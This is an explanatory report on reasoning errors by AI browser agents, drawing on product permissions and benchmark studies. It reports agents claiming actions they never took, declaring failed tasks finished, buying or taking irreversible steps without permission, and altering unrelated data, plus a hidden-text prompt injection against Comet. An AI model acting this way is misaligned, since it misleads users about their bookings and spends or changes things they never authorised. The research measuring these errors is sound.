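# Erroneous actions by AI browser agents caused by inaccurate reasoning, and whether they can be eliminated

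## What is a browser agent, and what counts as an erroneous action?

A browser agent is an AI system that operates a web browser to carry out a task for a user. It reads pages, clicks, types and submits forms on websites, most of which were designed for people. People use these agents to compare products, fill in registration forms, answer email or book travel. The agent is built around a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. Recent versions can also take in images. Software called the harness passes the page to the model and turns the model's output into clicks and keystrokes.

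Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released a tool for controlling a desktop and browser in October 2024. The search company Perplexity released a browser called Comet in July 2025, and OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas that October. By late 2026, browser agents could send messages from a user's account and pay with a stored card. They sometimes do the wrong thing even when nobody has attacked them. For example, a user might ask for a Friday flight and the agent books Saturday because the model misread the page or reasoned badly about the task. In December 2025, the advisory firm Gartner cited such errors as one reason for companies to block AI browsers, and its analysts doubted that the errors would ever go away entirely.

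### The agent's loop

A run begins with an instruction in plain words, such as "book the cheapest morning flight to Chicago on 14 May". The harness passes this to the model with a representation of the open page. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), which draws on a year of running a commercial browser agent, describes the two usual forms. One is a screenshot, from which the model has to work out where the buttons are, and the other is text. A page's raw code is too long (in Vardanyan's example, a single box labelled "Total Weight (kg)" can take up more than 100 lines), so many harnesses use the accessibility tree, a stripped-down outline of the page that browsers maintain for screen readers. In that outline, the same box takes up only a couple of lines and has a reference number.

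The model then reasons about what it has received and picks an action. Users of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent of July 2025 could read this reasoning next to a log of the actions, according to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*. Each action is a short command from a fixed set: click, type, scroll, go to an address. To fill in the weight, the model issues a command to type a given text into element 39, and the harness carries it out. The harness then captures the changed page and sends it to the model with a full or compressed history of the earlier steps. This repeats until the model judges the task finished or stops to ask the user something. The full record of what the agent saw, reasoned and did at each step is called the run's trajectory.

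Mistakes can enter at any point in this loop, including the end, because the model also decides when to stop. Even seeing the page correctly is difficult. In October 2025 Vardanyan tried Atlas on calendar widgets in which each day is a cell 24 pixels wide. The agent often failed to select the right day, and sometimes spent several minutes trying. That test was a year ago, on a product that no longer exists. The text outline has weaknesses too. Many sites leave buttons unlabelled, and when a dialog box covers part of the page, an agent may click on something behind it. Vardanyan concludes that current models reason well enough and that the design of the harness decides whether an agent works, though he has an interest in that conclusion because he founded a company that builds such harnesses. Whether the harness or the model's reasoning is at fault makes little difference to the user, because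 a model that misreads a calendar goes on to reason from a false belief about the page and makes the wrong booking.

### What the products may do without asking

OpenAI shut Atlas down on 9 August 2026 and moved its functions into a Google Chrome extension, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*. A large upgrade followed on 15 October. *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* (Rijo, 2026) describes the extension's two modes. In Chat, ChatGPT can only read the user's open tabs, while in Work it can click and type in them, so it can send messages and submit forms on sites where the user is already signed in.

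By default, ChatGPT asks before it works with each new website, as SMARTmania's *ChatGPT nyní umí nahlížet do záložek v prohlížeči* (2026) confirmed after the upgrade. The user can grant access for one conversation, grant it permanently for that site, or turn the question off for all sites. As of June, OpenAI's documentation, *Codex Chrome extension*, labelled the last option "Elevated Risk". The permission covers a whole website, not a particular click. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows* quotes OpenAI as saying at the July launch that users of Work can "approve important actions", but the phrase doesn't specify which actions are important. In one of the sample prompts that OpenAI published in October, the user has to supply the safeguard by asking ChatGPT to fill out a registration form "and stop before submitting".

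Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, as of August 2026, describes three modes. In manual mode, Claude asks before each action or, in the older version of the side panel, asks the user to approve a plan. In automatic mode, the default in the newer side panel, Claude keeps working while a check reviews each action for safety. In the third mode, nothing checks the actions. Limits on certain kinds of action apply in every mode. Claude must get explicit permission before it enters potentially sensitive information into a website or grants an authorisation, and it may not make purchases, create accounts or permanently delete emails and files. These limits don't cover sending messages, so in automatic mode Claude could email the wrong person without asking on most sites, unless the safety check stopped it. Anthropic advises users to stay close when money, important files or messages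 sent in their name are involved.

The newest permission given to agents is to buy things. On 29 September OpenAI introduced dots, agents that run on a computer in the cloud and keep working between conversations. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) say that users define what a dot may do on its own. Since 13 November dots can also pay for things through ChatGPT Wallet, which requires a security check for every purchase, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) describes the process: the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves with a fingerprint or face scan. For now, only Pro subscribers in the United States can use the feature. Meta's agent, Muse, asks for a similar check, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information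 to ChatGPT* (2026).

OpenAI plans to let users set spending limits and approve certain purchases in advance, so that the dot can complete them more autonomously, according to Financial Express' *What is ChatGPT Wallet, and how to set it up*. The same article puts Muse at more than 10 million users, but DoorDash and Uber report few orders from agents so far. Amazon, Delta and United do not let agents buy on their sites. Google has built an agent function called auto browse into Chrome, and Perplexity's Comet was one of the two browsers Gartner's analysts used as examples.

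### Defining the error

An erroneous action is an action on a website that departs from what the user asked for or authorised because of the agent's own reasoning, not an attacker. For example, an agent that buys the right printer for 400 dollars when the user set a limit of 300 has bought what the user asked for but spent more than the user authorised. Many erroneous actions are harmless because the agent or the user notices them in time, as when a wrong date in a form is corrected before anyone submits it. The more serious errors are consequential actions, which have an effect outside the browser that is difficult or impossible to reverse, such as paying, sending or deleting.

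People often confuse these errors with prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page so that the agent will follow them. The security team at the browser company Brave demonstrated such an attack against Comet by placing text on a page that human readers could not see, for instance white text on a white background. When the user asked for a summary of the page, Comet followed the hidden text and fetched one-time passwords from the user's email. An attack and an error can have the same result, such as a payment to the wrong party. If the agent would have done the same thing without the attacker's text, it made an error, and a defence against attackers will not help. For example, Anthropic says the safety check in Claude's automatic mode looks for problems such as stolen data and prompt injection, and a booking for the wrong Saturday resembles neither.

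An agent that fails a task without any effect has not taken an erroneous action. When Atlas struggled with a calendar for several minutes and failed, the user lost only time. If it had selected the neighbouring day and continued to the payment page, the same weakness would have caused an erroneous action, and soon a consequential one. Test results that count only completed tasks record both outcomes as failures, so they are a poor guide to how much damage an agent does.

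The error that most people know from language models is a false statement in a chat. A chatbot that gives the wrong departure time misinforms its user but changes nothing on any website. A browser agent can also make this kind of error, for instance by reporting a booking that it never made.

Some cases are borderline. Gartner's analysts worry about employees who have an agent complete their compulsory security training. The agent does what its user wants, so this is misuse by the employee. If an agent types a password into a fake login page, this counts as an attack because the deception comes from outside, even though the agent might have detected it with better reasoning.

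### Why a signed-in browser raises the cost

When a chatbot makes a mistake in text, it normally has consequences only if someone reads the answer, believes it and acts on it, and that person may notice the mistake first. A browser agent takes the action itself, without that person in between. Once the user has signed in, a website is unlikely to treat the agent's click differently from the user's own, so the airline issues the ticket and the mail service delivers the message.

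The agent can also have access to much of a user's data. According to OpenAI's documentation for its Chrome extension, the permissions a user accepts when installing it may include the right to "read and change all your data on all websites", and the company recommends the extension for sites that need a login, such as Gmail, Salesforce or a firm's internal tools. Vardanyan writes that on the web "a single wrong action can cause irreversible damage", and argues that even a 1% rate of vulnerability is too high for an agent with full access to banking, email and company systems. His 1% argument is about attacks, but it also applies to the agent's own errors, because the agent has the same access in both cases.

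### Gartner's advice to block AI browsers

*Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*, an advisory by Gartner analysts Dennis Xu, Evgeny Mirolyubov and John Watts, is the best-known statement of the problem. The advisory is behind a paywall, so the public knows it through press accounts and a later article by Xu. According to Decision Marketing's *Gartner urges brands to block agentic AI browsers ‘now’*, the analysts define an AI browser by two features: a sidebar that can summarise or translate what is on the screen, and the ability to complete tasks on websites, especially where the user is signed in.

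Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists erroneous actions due to "inaccurate reasoning" as a separate risk from prompt injection and from expensive but incorrect company purchases, such as the wrong flights. The other risks it lists are stolen credentials, skipped training and the loss of sensitive data to the cloud services behind the browser. Gartner's analysts wrote that "eliminating all risks is unlikely" and that erroneous actions "will remain a concern". They suggested that organisations with low risk tolerance may have to block AI browsers for the longer term. Thurrott's *Gartner*, a news post on the advisory, quotes them as saying that merely understanding the risks would take "years, not months".

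This is expert judgement. The analysts imagine that an agent with access to a company's purchasing system could buy the wrong flights or office supplies, but the press accounts include no count of actual cases.

Critics object mainly to the remedy, a blanket ban. Javvad Malik of KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, told Infosecurity Magazine that such bans "are rarely sustainable long-term strategies" and that firms should assess the particular AI services behind each browser. Security Boulevard's opinion piece *Gartner's AI Browser Ban* (2025) goes further, arguing that employees will get around the ban and that the ability to act on a user's behalf is spreading anyway into Microsoft 365, Slack and other software that no company can do without. The piece also recommends specific security vendors, which is reason for some caution, but later events support part of its argument.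 Atlas, which Gartner named as an example, is gone, and what it did now happens inside Chrome. A company that blocked Atlas in December 2025 and did nothing since would have blocked very little. But none of this makes the agents more accurate, so their errors will spread with them.

Gartner has advised a temporary block on AI browsers, with some room for experiments. In Computer Weekly's *Why organisations must block AI browsers*, Xu advises companies to hold off on pilots until the technology is more secure and reliable. Those that do experiment should choose users who understand AI well, give them only low-risk tasks, and have them watch the agent and stop it when it behaves oddly. The Japanese translation, *企業がAIブラウザを当面禁止すべき理由* (Xu, 2026), dates the article to January 2026. It seems to be Gartner's latest public statement on the subject, and the press does not appear to have reported any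 later revision for clients.

### Three meanings of "eliminated"

Whether erroneous actions can be eliminated depends on what "eliminated" means. In the strictest sense, it means the agent never makes an error, such as picking the wrong day in a calendar, on any site or for any user. A weaker sense requires only that the agent make no consequential errors. It may pick the wrong day as long as something stops the mistake from leading to a payment, whether a software check, the user at the approval screen, or a rule that bars the agent from making payments. Anthropic's ban on purchases meets this weaker standard for one kind of action, but it also means the agent can't shop for the user.

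The weakest reading is that there are no uncompensated losses. The agent books and pays for the wrong flight, but the airline, the card issuer or the agent's developer reimburses the user. OpenAI relies partly on this when it stresses that purchases through its Wallet keep the card's existing protections for eligible disputes. Compensation works best for financial losses. It does much less for someone who missed a funeral because of the wrong flight, or whose private message went to a colleague. An agent that met the strictest standard would also meet the other two, but an agent that met those two might not meet the strictest. Gartner's prediction that erroneous actions will remain a concern could therefore be right about the errors themselves even if few of them leave the user worse off.

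## How does an agent come to buy or book the wrong thing?

A user might tell a browser agent, "Book me a return flight from Chicago to Portland, Oregon, out on Friday 14 May and back on Monday 17 May. It has to be refundable, and I don't want to pay more than 450 dollars in total." The request is fairly clear, but the agent still has to work out what the user wants, enter the right cities and dates, choose among dozens of flights, check the refund rules, add up the price and pay. It can make a reasoning error at any of these steps and still complete the booking.

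Most of the evidence on where agents go wrong comes from shopping tests, in which researchers can compare the agent's choice with what the customer wanted. The most detailed list of error types is in *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a report by a Microsoft team that trains small models to operate a browser. The team based the list on mistakes it had seen while developing its agents, then had a language model read the record of each run and mark the errors. The runs came from three benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), all on live websites: WebVoyager, the easiest; Online-Mind2Web; and WebTailBench, the hardest. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model tested for comparison.

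| Error found in GPT-5.4's runs | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | WebTailBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely wrong product, place, person or service | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Wrong value or broken condition | 13.1% | 17.0% | 25.9% |
| Silent substitution | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Claim that contradicts the page | 11.3% | 15.2% | 19.2% |
| Claim with no basis at all | 11.5% | 9.8% | 10.8% |
| Miscounting, wrong arithmetic or misreading | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
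| Part of the task left undone | 72.2% | 80.3% | 91.5% |
| Irreversible step without permission | 0.2% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| Unrequested side effect | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Click that misses its target | 17.1% | 31.0% | 31.0% |
| Website blocks the agent or breaks | 2.4% | 4.1% | 12.2% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because one run can contain several errors. Awadallah and colleagues do not say what they are percentages of, but they are probably shares of the runs in which the judge found at least one error. They can hardly be shares of all runs, since GPT-5.4 completed 93.4% of the WebVoyager tasks and the judge marked 72.2% for unfinished work.

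Unfinished work is by far the largest category, but an agent that gives up before the payment page buys nothing, so the smaller categories are more relevant to wrong purchases.

### Misreading the request

"Return flight" can mean a round trip or only the flight home. The two dates in the request show that the user wants a round trip, but an agent that assumes the second meaning will look for a one-way ticket from Portland to Chicago and may book it. Such gross misreadings seem to be rare. The judge found an entirely wrong product, place, person or service in less than 1% of GPT-5.4's runs on each benchmark, and in no more than 1.4% of the smallest Fara model's runs.

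Agents have more trouble with wishes that the user expressed earlier or somewhere else. *ShopSimulator* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated shop built at the Chinese company Alibaba and stocked with about 20,000 real products. In some tasks the agent received a profile of the customer, with details such as age, spending habits and favourite brands. In the tasks that Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, failed, about 56% of its mistakes with the profile came from ignoring part of it and 36% from reading too much into it. In the Portland example, an agent that knows the user often flies with one airline might treat that airline as a requirement and rule out the only refundable fare under 450 dollars.

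An agent can also invent a preference. In *Shopping Companion*, another Alibaba study, Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built tasks in which an agent must find a customer's preferences in a long record of past conversations and recommend matching products. OpenAI's GPT-5 failed 69 of the 200 tasks it was given. In seven of those failures, it claimed a preference without opening the conversation that was supposed to contain it, relying instead on fragments from a search.

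Mistakes at this stage are serious because every later step builds on them. GPT-5 usually spent only the first two or three turns on the customer's preferences, then searched for products until the end of the run. If a flight agent wrongly infers that the user hates early departures, it will discard the right flight before comparing prices, however well it searches.

### Choosing the wrong city or date

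An agent might type "Portland" into the destination box and get two suggestions, one in Oregon and one in Maine. If it takes the first, it may book a flight to the wrong city. The Fara judge rarely found choices that were wholly wrong like this, and near misses are much more common.

Awadallah and colleagues asked the middle-sized Fara model to find five chemistry research jobs in Madison, Wisconsin, on LinkedIn, each marked as open to early applicants. The agent searched for jobs in Madison, closed a pop-up, scrolled through the results and took notes on the listings with the early-applicant label. One of the five jobs it chose was in Verona, a different town in Wisconsin. The agent had apparently relied on the search to filter by location. The judge gave the run 0.94 out of 1 for its intermediate steps but counted the result as a failure.

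The same thing can happen with the flight. The agent enters 14 and 17 May correctly, and the site shows cheaper fares for neighbouring days above the results. By now the agent is comparing prices, so it picks a return flight on Sunday 16 May because it costs 60 dollars less, without rechecking the date in the request.

Such wrong values and broken conditions appeared in 13.1% of GPT-5.4's counted runs on WebVoyager and 25.9% on WebTailBench. The smallest Fara model's rate on WebTailBench was 40.7%. Wang and colleagues found the same weakness when they sorted Claude's errors by type of action. In the simulated shop, its most common bad click was on something that violated a customer's explicit requirement.

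Agents drop some conditions more often than others. Wang and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on their shopping tasks. In tasks where the customer stated everything at once, the trained model kept to the price limit 86% of the time, but on average it matched only 47% of the required options, such as size and colour. One likely reason is that the price appears in every search result, while the agent has to open the product page to see the options. The shop also stocked about 120 similar products in each of its smallest categories, so an agent could easily find something almost right. Flight sites similarly show the price beside each flight and often put the refund rules behind a link.

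### Assuming that the ticket is refundable

Suppose the agent finds a fare called "Flex" for $430. It reasons that flexible tickets are refundable and selects the fare without opening the airline's rules, which are one click away. Under those rules, passengers can change a Flex ticket for free but can't get a refund.

The most common cause of failure in Yu and colleagues' study was that the agent claimed a product had a feature without confirming it. This happened in 27 of GPT-5's 69 failed runs (39.1%). The agent typically inferred the feature from the product's title. For example, it described products as "ultrasonic" or "pet-safe" without opening the full product description, although it had a tool to do so.

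In another 11 failures, the agent had to pick several products from one shop so that a voucher would apply, but it combined products from different shops without checking the seller. This is much the same omission, and the two groups together account for 38 of the 69 failures, or 55%. An agent booking the flight would make a similar mistake if it combined two one-way tickets from different airlines after checking the refund rules of only one.

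An unsupported belief doesn't always lead to a wrong purchase. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, September 2026) gives an example from a simulated grocery order. The agent recommended a black liquorice as "slightly crunchy" when the shop's catalogue described it as chewy. The customer chose a different liquorice, and the final cart was correct. If the customer had wanted something crunchy and trusted the description, the false claim would have caused a wrong purchase.

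Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde tested eight agents built on models that anyone can download. For six of them, around 5 to 6% of the claims about product features had no support in the catalogue, compared with roughly 24 to 25% for the other two. A language model judged whether the claims were supported, and the researchers did not check its judgments against human ones.

In both studies, the agents called ready-made tools that returned search results and product data, rather than using a browser. They didn't have to find the right link on a page, so a badly designed website can't explain their failure to check. Checking takes more effort on a real booking site, because the agent has to find the fare rules and may have to read several paragraphs of legal text.

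### Replacing what is sold out

The agent now finds that the refundable fare for Friday is sold out. It could tell the user, or it could make a silent substitution by booking the non-refundable fare on the same flight without telling them. The agent may reason correctly that the user mainly wants to get to Portland, but also assume that a similar ticket is better than none, which the user never said.

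The Fara judge hardly ever found this error. Its highest figures were 0.4% for GPT-5.4 and 1.9% for the smallest Fara model. Awadallah and colleagues also describe a run in which their agent correctly handled a request to reserve a room at the Legoland Hotel in California from 30 October to 2 November. The agent entered the dates on the booking site Orbitz, saw that the hotel was listed as sold out, and reported this, although the instruction had told it to do so if there were no rooms.

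These low figures may not mean much, because many tests give the agent little reason to substitute anything, whereas real flights often sell out. Two e-commerce experts checked every task in Yu and colleagues' benchmark to make sure the shop's search engine could find a suitable product. In Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde's main tests, the customer never asked for anything the shop didn't have.

### Miscalculating, and buying too much

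Some sites list the outbound and return fares separately. If the flight to Portland costs 239 dollars and the flight back costs 228, the total is 467, which is over the 450-dollar limit. An agent that compares each fare with the limit separately will accept both, and an agent that adds incorrectly might get 447.

Arithmetic alone seems to be a minor problem. The Fara category for miscounting, bad sums and similar misreadings never exceeded 0.5% for GPT-5.4. In the September study, 1.1% to 4.5% of the agents' claims about prices, stock and totals were wrong. Half of Yu and colleagues' tasks involved a budget and a voucher, yet none of their six failure categories is about wrong sums. The agent that compares each fare with the limit does its arithmetic correctly but applies the limit to the wrong number, which would probably be classed as a broken condition in the Fara list.

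Buying too much is a more serious problem, and a test that checks only whether the customer got everything they requested can miss it. At the payment stage, a flight agent might book two seats for one traveller, accept travel insurance nobody asked for, or resubmit the form because the page was slow to respond.

Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde designed their study to detect such cases. Before each conversation, their software set a hidden list of the products and quantities a simulated customer wanted. Afterwards, it replayed every successful change to the cart and compared the result with the list. In one run, the agent put all 15 products the customer wanted in the cart, along with 13 others. It also added nine units of an item when the customer wanted only one. Only about a third of the units in the cart matched the list.

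The agent in that run used Qwen3.5-35B, which found more of the wanted items than any other model in the study. It also made about 44 tool calls per conversation, while most of the others made 15 to 33. The extra calls seem to have helped it find items but also led it to buy too many. None of the eight agents got the cart exactly right in more than 57% of the general shopping trials.

Yu and colleagues found a milder version of the same fault in nine of GPT-5's 69 failures, where the agent recommended several products when the task called for exactly one.

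### Paying when the user only asked for a search

If a user asks an agent to find a flight and it books one, the booking is an error even if the ticket is perfect, because the agent had no permission to buy. OpenAI's early agent Operator bought a carton of eggs for a user who had only asked it to find some.

Developers set different rules for when an agent needs the user's permission. The Fara models learn to treat "book me a flight" as a request to prepare the booking. The agent should fill in the details and ask for whatever is missing. Unless the user has explicitly allowed it to submit, it should also ask again before submitting anything irreversible. Under this rule, the agent in the Portland example would have to stop before paying, although many people would say the user had already told it to go ahead.

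In the Fara tests, GPT-5.4 took an irreversible step without permission in 0.2 to 1.4% of the counted runs. The risk in ordinary use is probably higher, because an agent can pass a WebTailBench task even if it stops for lack of the user's personal details before reaching a payment step.

Wang and colleagues let their agents complete purchases, and the results were much worse. In conversations where the customer revealed requirements gradually, almost 80% of Claude's errors at the buying step were purchases made without confirming important details or after the customer had said no. The researchers attributed this to a lack of caution, but their own conflicting instructions were partly to blame. They told the agent to confirm every purchase and never buy after a refusal, but also to buy the most suitable item without confirmation if the customer was still unsatisfied at the end of the conversation.

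Wang and colleagues counted the failure to ask for missing information separately, at 9.4%. That error arises from an incomplete request, which can't explain why an agent buys after the customer has clearly refused.

In the September study, an agent using OpenAI's downloadable model GPT-OSS made 15.3% of its cart additions before the customer had confirmed the variant and quantity. This is far less serious than paying too early, because the customer can still remove the item.

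At the end of the run, the agent may also report an action it never took. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde compared the agents' statements about the cart with the log of their actions. Depending on the model, 5.0% to 15.8% of the reported actions had no matching entry in the log. In one conversation, a customer asked for a cap and a woollen hat. The agent replied that it had added both, but the customer pointed out that the cart hadn't changed. A false report like this can leave a traveller without a ticket, or with two if the user notices the missing booking, books again, and the delayed first booking then goes through.

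### Errors of perception, clicking and memory

Different kinds of error can lead an agent to make the same wrong booking, so the booking alone doesn't show which one occurred. Suppose a user wanted a ticket for 14 May and the agent booked 15 May. The model may have misread the 14 in the screenshot as a 15, which is an error of perception. It may have read the date correctly but clicked a few pixels too far to the right. It may have had the right date at the start and lost it by the time the calendar opened, which is an error of memory. The fourth possibility, and the only error of reasoning in the narrow sense, is that the model still had the right date available but concluded that a day later would do just as well.

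These errors need different fixes. A larger on-screen calendar helps prevent bad clicks, but it doesn't help an agent that treats Saturday as close enough to Friday.

Clicking errors are the easiest to isolate, because the agent's stated intention can be compared with where it clicked. The Fara judge found clicks that missed their intended target in 17.1% of GPT-5.4's counted runs on WebVoyager and in 31.0% on each of the other two benchmarks. Missed clicks were therefore more common than broken conditions. Many are probably harmless, since the next screenshot shows the agent that nothing has happened. A missed click in a small calendar is more dangerous, because it selects a neighbouring day and the page looks normal afterwards.

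Perception errors are harder to isolate. One category in the Fara list, references to a button or field that isn't on the screen, accounted for 2.5 to 7.1% with GPT-5.4. But the much larger category of claims that contradict the page includes both misread text and wrong conclusions from text the agent read correctly, and it's often impossible to tell from the record of a run which occurred.

Memory errors depend partly on how the developers built the agent. The Fara models keep a full record of their thoughts and actions but only the three most recent screenshots. If such an agent sees the refund rules early in the run and doesn't write them down, it will no longer have them when it chooses the fare. Awadallah and colleagues therefore gave the models a command for storing facts, such as a price from an earlier page.

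An experiment by Yu and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much memory matters. GPT-5 succeeded in 64.5% of the tasks when it had to search old conversations for the customer's preferences, and in 79.0% when the researchers gave it the relevant conversations. This eliminated about two fifths of the failures, but the rest remained even though the agent had the right information about the customer.

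This result fits poorly with the researchers' own breakdown of the failed runs, in which they attributed only about 20% of failures to mistakes in finding the preferences. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the gap suggests that labeling failures afterward can miss an early cause. If an agent starts from a wrong preference and later recommends a product without checking it, a reviewer may notice only the second mistake.

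### How many failures are due to reasoning?

The published shares of failures due to each cause vary widely. Reviewers for OpenWebRL, a project on training web agents, examined 100 failures by hand and attributed 27% to limits of reasoning and knowledge and 51% to problems with access and the environment. But in the Fara tests, such problems appeared in only 2.4 to 12.2% of GPT-5.4's counted runs, and Yu and colleagues have no category for them.

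Much of this difference comes from the test conditions. Live websites block automated visitors, demand a login or fail to load. Awadallah and colleagues used a commercial service to reduce blocking and reran blocked tasks by another route, which removed many failures that a reviewer would otherwise have attributed to access problems. Yu and colleagues used a stored catalogue without a website, so almost any failure had to be the agent's own. The simulated shop in Wang and colleagues' study also had no login pages. The main external source of errors there was the language model that played the customer, and the researchers put its errors at less than 8%.

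Yu and colleagues gave each failed run one label, so their categories add up to 100%. The Fara judge could mark several errors in the same run, so a run with a missed click, a broken condition and an unfinished task counts in three categories. Its figures therefore can't be turned into a single share of failures caused by reasoning.

The categories also differ. If an agent stops before checking the refund rules, it has left part of the task undone under the Fara list, while Yu and colleagues would probably say that it failed to verify an attribute. Both descriptions are correct, but only the second sounds like a reasoning error.

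People labeled the failures in the OpenWebRL review, but language models did most of the labeling in the other studies. Wang and colleagues worked out their error types by hand from a small set of tasks, then had GPT-5 classify all the failed runs. Yu and colleagues used a language model both to describe each failure and to group the descriptions into categories. Their automatic judge agreed with human annotators about 95% of the time on whether a run had succeeded, but that is easier to decide than why it failed. The most reliable labels are those for the cart contents in Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde's study, because a fixed rule compares the cart with the customer's list, with no interpretation by a model. These labels can identify an error, such as nine units in the cart instead of one, but not the reasoning behind it.

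Most of the 51% in the OpenWebRL review probably did no harm, since an agent that can't get past a login page usually buys nothing. An agent that mistakes a Flex fare for a refundable one isn't blocked and goes on to pay. Reasoning errors may therefore cause a much larger share of wrong bookings than of failed runs, though none of these studies measured this directly.

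## Why do agents report success when the task has failed?

A browser agent booking a flight can't directly see the airline's records. After it clicks "Pay", it judges whether the booking succeeded from the next page and its own record of what it was trying to do. If the page displays "Thank you for your booking", the model infers that the booking exists and ends the run. This inference is usually correct because most confirmation messages are true, but when it's wrong, the user may not find out before reaching the airport.

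The agent could check by opening the list of bookings and looking for the flight. That takes a few extra steps, which the basic loop doesn't require.

An agent can also assume an action succeeded because it intended to take it. Once the model has written that it will add a woollen hat to the cart, it may carry on as if the hat were there. This could explain why some agents in Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde's study announced actions that never happened.

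Sometimes an agent reports success because it thinks it has finished when it has done only part of the task. *GTA* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines 100 failed runs on tasks that required information from several web pages. In 40, the agent stopped early, for example after finding only some of the evidence. These agents used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and only looked things up, so the figure is weak evidence of how often agents stop early when making bookings.

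### A return that never went through

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) introduces BreakingWeb, a benchmark from Duke University and Amazon that tests how agents cope when something on a website goes wrong. In one task, an agent using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item on a copy of Amazon's shop. The agent submitted the return, but the benchmark's software intercepted the request before the shop could record it and sent back a forged reply with the code 200, which web servers use to report success. The agent declared the run finished at step 5 without checking the order's status. On an unmodified copy of the site, the same agent completed the return correctly.

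In another task, on a copy of the trading app Robinhood, the same model had to sell its user's worst-performing holding and buy more of the best-performing one. The site rejected the first orders with an error, and the agent sensibly tried a different order form. The site then returned a fake success response with the status "pending". At step 22 the agent reported that it had sold all 92 shares of the losing fund, although no sale had taken place and, this time, the page it was viewing contained evidence against its conclusion.

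### How BreakingWeb works

BreakingWeb has 519 tasks on seven self-hosted websites: copies of Gmail, Amazon, Reddit, Robinhood and Booking, plus a course website and a patient portal. Each agent attempts each task twice with the same instruction, once on the normal site and once with a complication added. Some complications are in the content, such as near-identical decoy products. Others scramble timestamps in the site's data, delay or forge server replies, or hide a button on the page.

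Every complication had to resemble a fault that real users encounter, leave a trace the agent could detect, and still allow a competent user to finish the task. For instance, the software that produces fake success messages blocks only the first few requests, so an agent that checks the result and tries again will succeed.

The score depends only on the data stored by the site, not on what the agent reports. To pass, an agent must make every required change and leave protected data alone. If the task is to mark five unread invoice emails as read, an agent that marks only four fails, and so does one that marks all five but also an unrelated message.

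Yin and colleagues tested six models in browser-use, an open-source harness that gives the model a text outline of the page. They call a run a belief failure if the agent declares the task finished but a required change is missing.

| Model | Passed, normal sites | Passed, changed sites | Failed, among runs declared finished on changed sites | Belief failures, share of classified failures | Overreach, share of classified failures |
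|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 44.5% | 54% | 70.8% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.2% | 42.6% | 57% | 73.5% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3% | 35.1% | 65% | 76.9% | 21.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.5% | 31.6% | 55% | 61.6% | 13.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.3% | 28.1% | 58% | 78.5% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 33.1% | 15.2% | 85% | 82.7% | 15.0% |

On average, the pass rate fell by 22.9 percentage points. Each agent failed on 40 to 68% of the tasks it had solved on the normal sites.

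On the changed sites, 54 to 85% of the runs that the agent declared finished had failed, depending on the model. The Gemini and GPT agents declared at least 99% of their runs finished, so a user could learn almost nothing from the declaration. The two Claude agents declared only about 65% of their runs finished, but those declarations were wrong about as often.

### What counts as a belief failure

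Belief failures made up 75% of the six agents' classified failures. Yin and colleagues excluded 250 of the 2,091 failed runs from that calculation, mostly because the run had stopped without the agent declaring it finished. If those runs are included, the share is about 66%.

Belief failures include cases where the agent bought something, but not the correct product. In one task, an agent using Opus 4.7 had to order the best-value item among five-star home and kitchen products costing 50 to 100 dollars. The researchers had added several decoys with the same rating. The agent sorted the products by rating, ordered the first result, and reported that it had bought the highest-rated product. This counted as a belief failure because the correct product was missing from the orders.

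Belief failures therefore include both purchases that never happened and purchases of the wrong item, and Yin and colleagues do not count the two separately. Either error wastes the user's time and may cause a missed deadline, but a wrong purchase also costs money until the shop refunds it.

A run may also count as a belief failure when the agent ends it without claiming success, for instance by admitting that it got stuck. This probably doesn't explain most cases. In about 62% of all classified failures, the agent declared the run finished with a change missing, and its last piece of reasoning contained a word such as "saved", "confirmed" or "successfully". Searching for keywords is crude, though, because it would also pick up "not saved".

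### Why agents that only see screenshots fail differently

Yin and colleagues also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 in a harness that shows the model only screenshots. These agents passed 10 to 34% of the tasks on the normal sites. On the changed sites, 57% of their classified failures were action failures, in which the agent never declared the run finished. In most of these failures, the agent got stuck repeating the same action at least five times in a row.

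A text agent can pick a button by its reference number, while a screenshot agent has to click the right spot on the page. If the screenshot agent misses, the page stays the same and the agent may click the same spot again. Only the text harness passes on an error message when an action fails.

Screenshot agents are no better than text agents at judging their own work. They declared success on only 38 to 51% of their runs on the changed sites, and 65 to 94% of the runs they declared successful had failed. Even with screenshots, GPT-5.4's failures were mostly belief failures. If the other two models clicked more accurately, they would probably reach the end of more tasks and then wrongly report success, as the text agents do.

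### Overreach

An agent overreaches when it makes every required change but also alters something it should have left alone, such as the unrelated email in the invoice task. Overreach accounted for 18% of the text agents' classified failures. A user can easily miss it because the change they asked for is there when they look.

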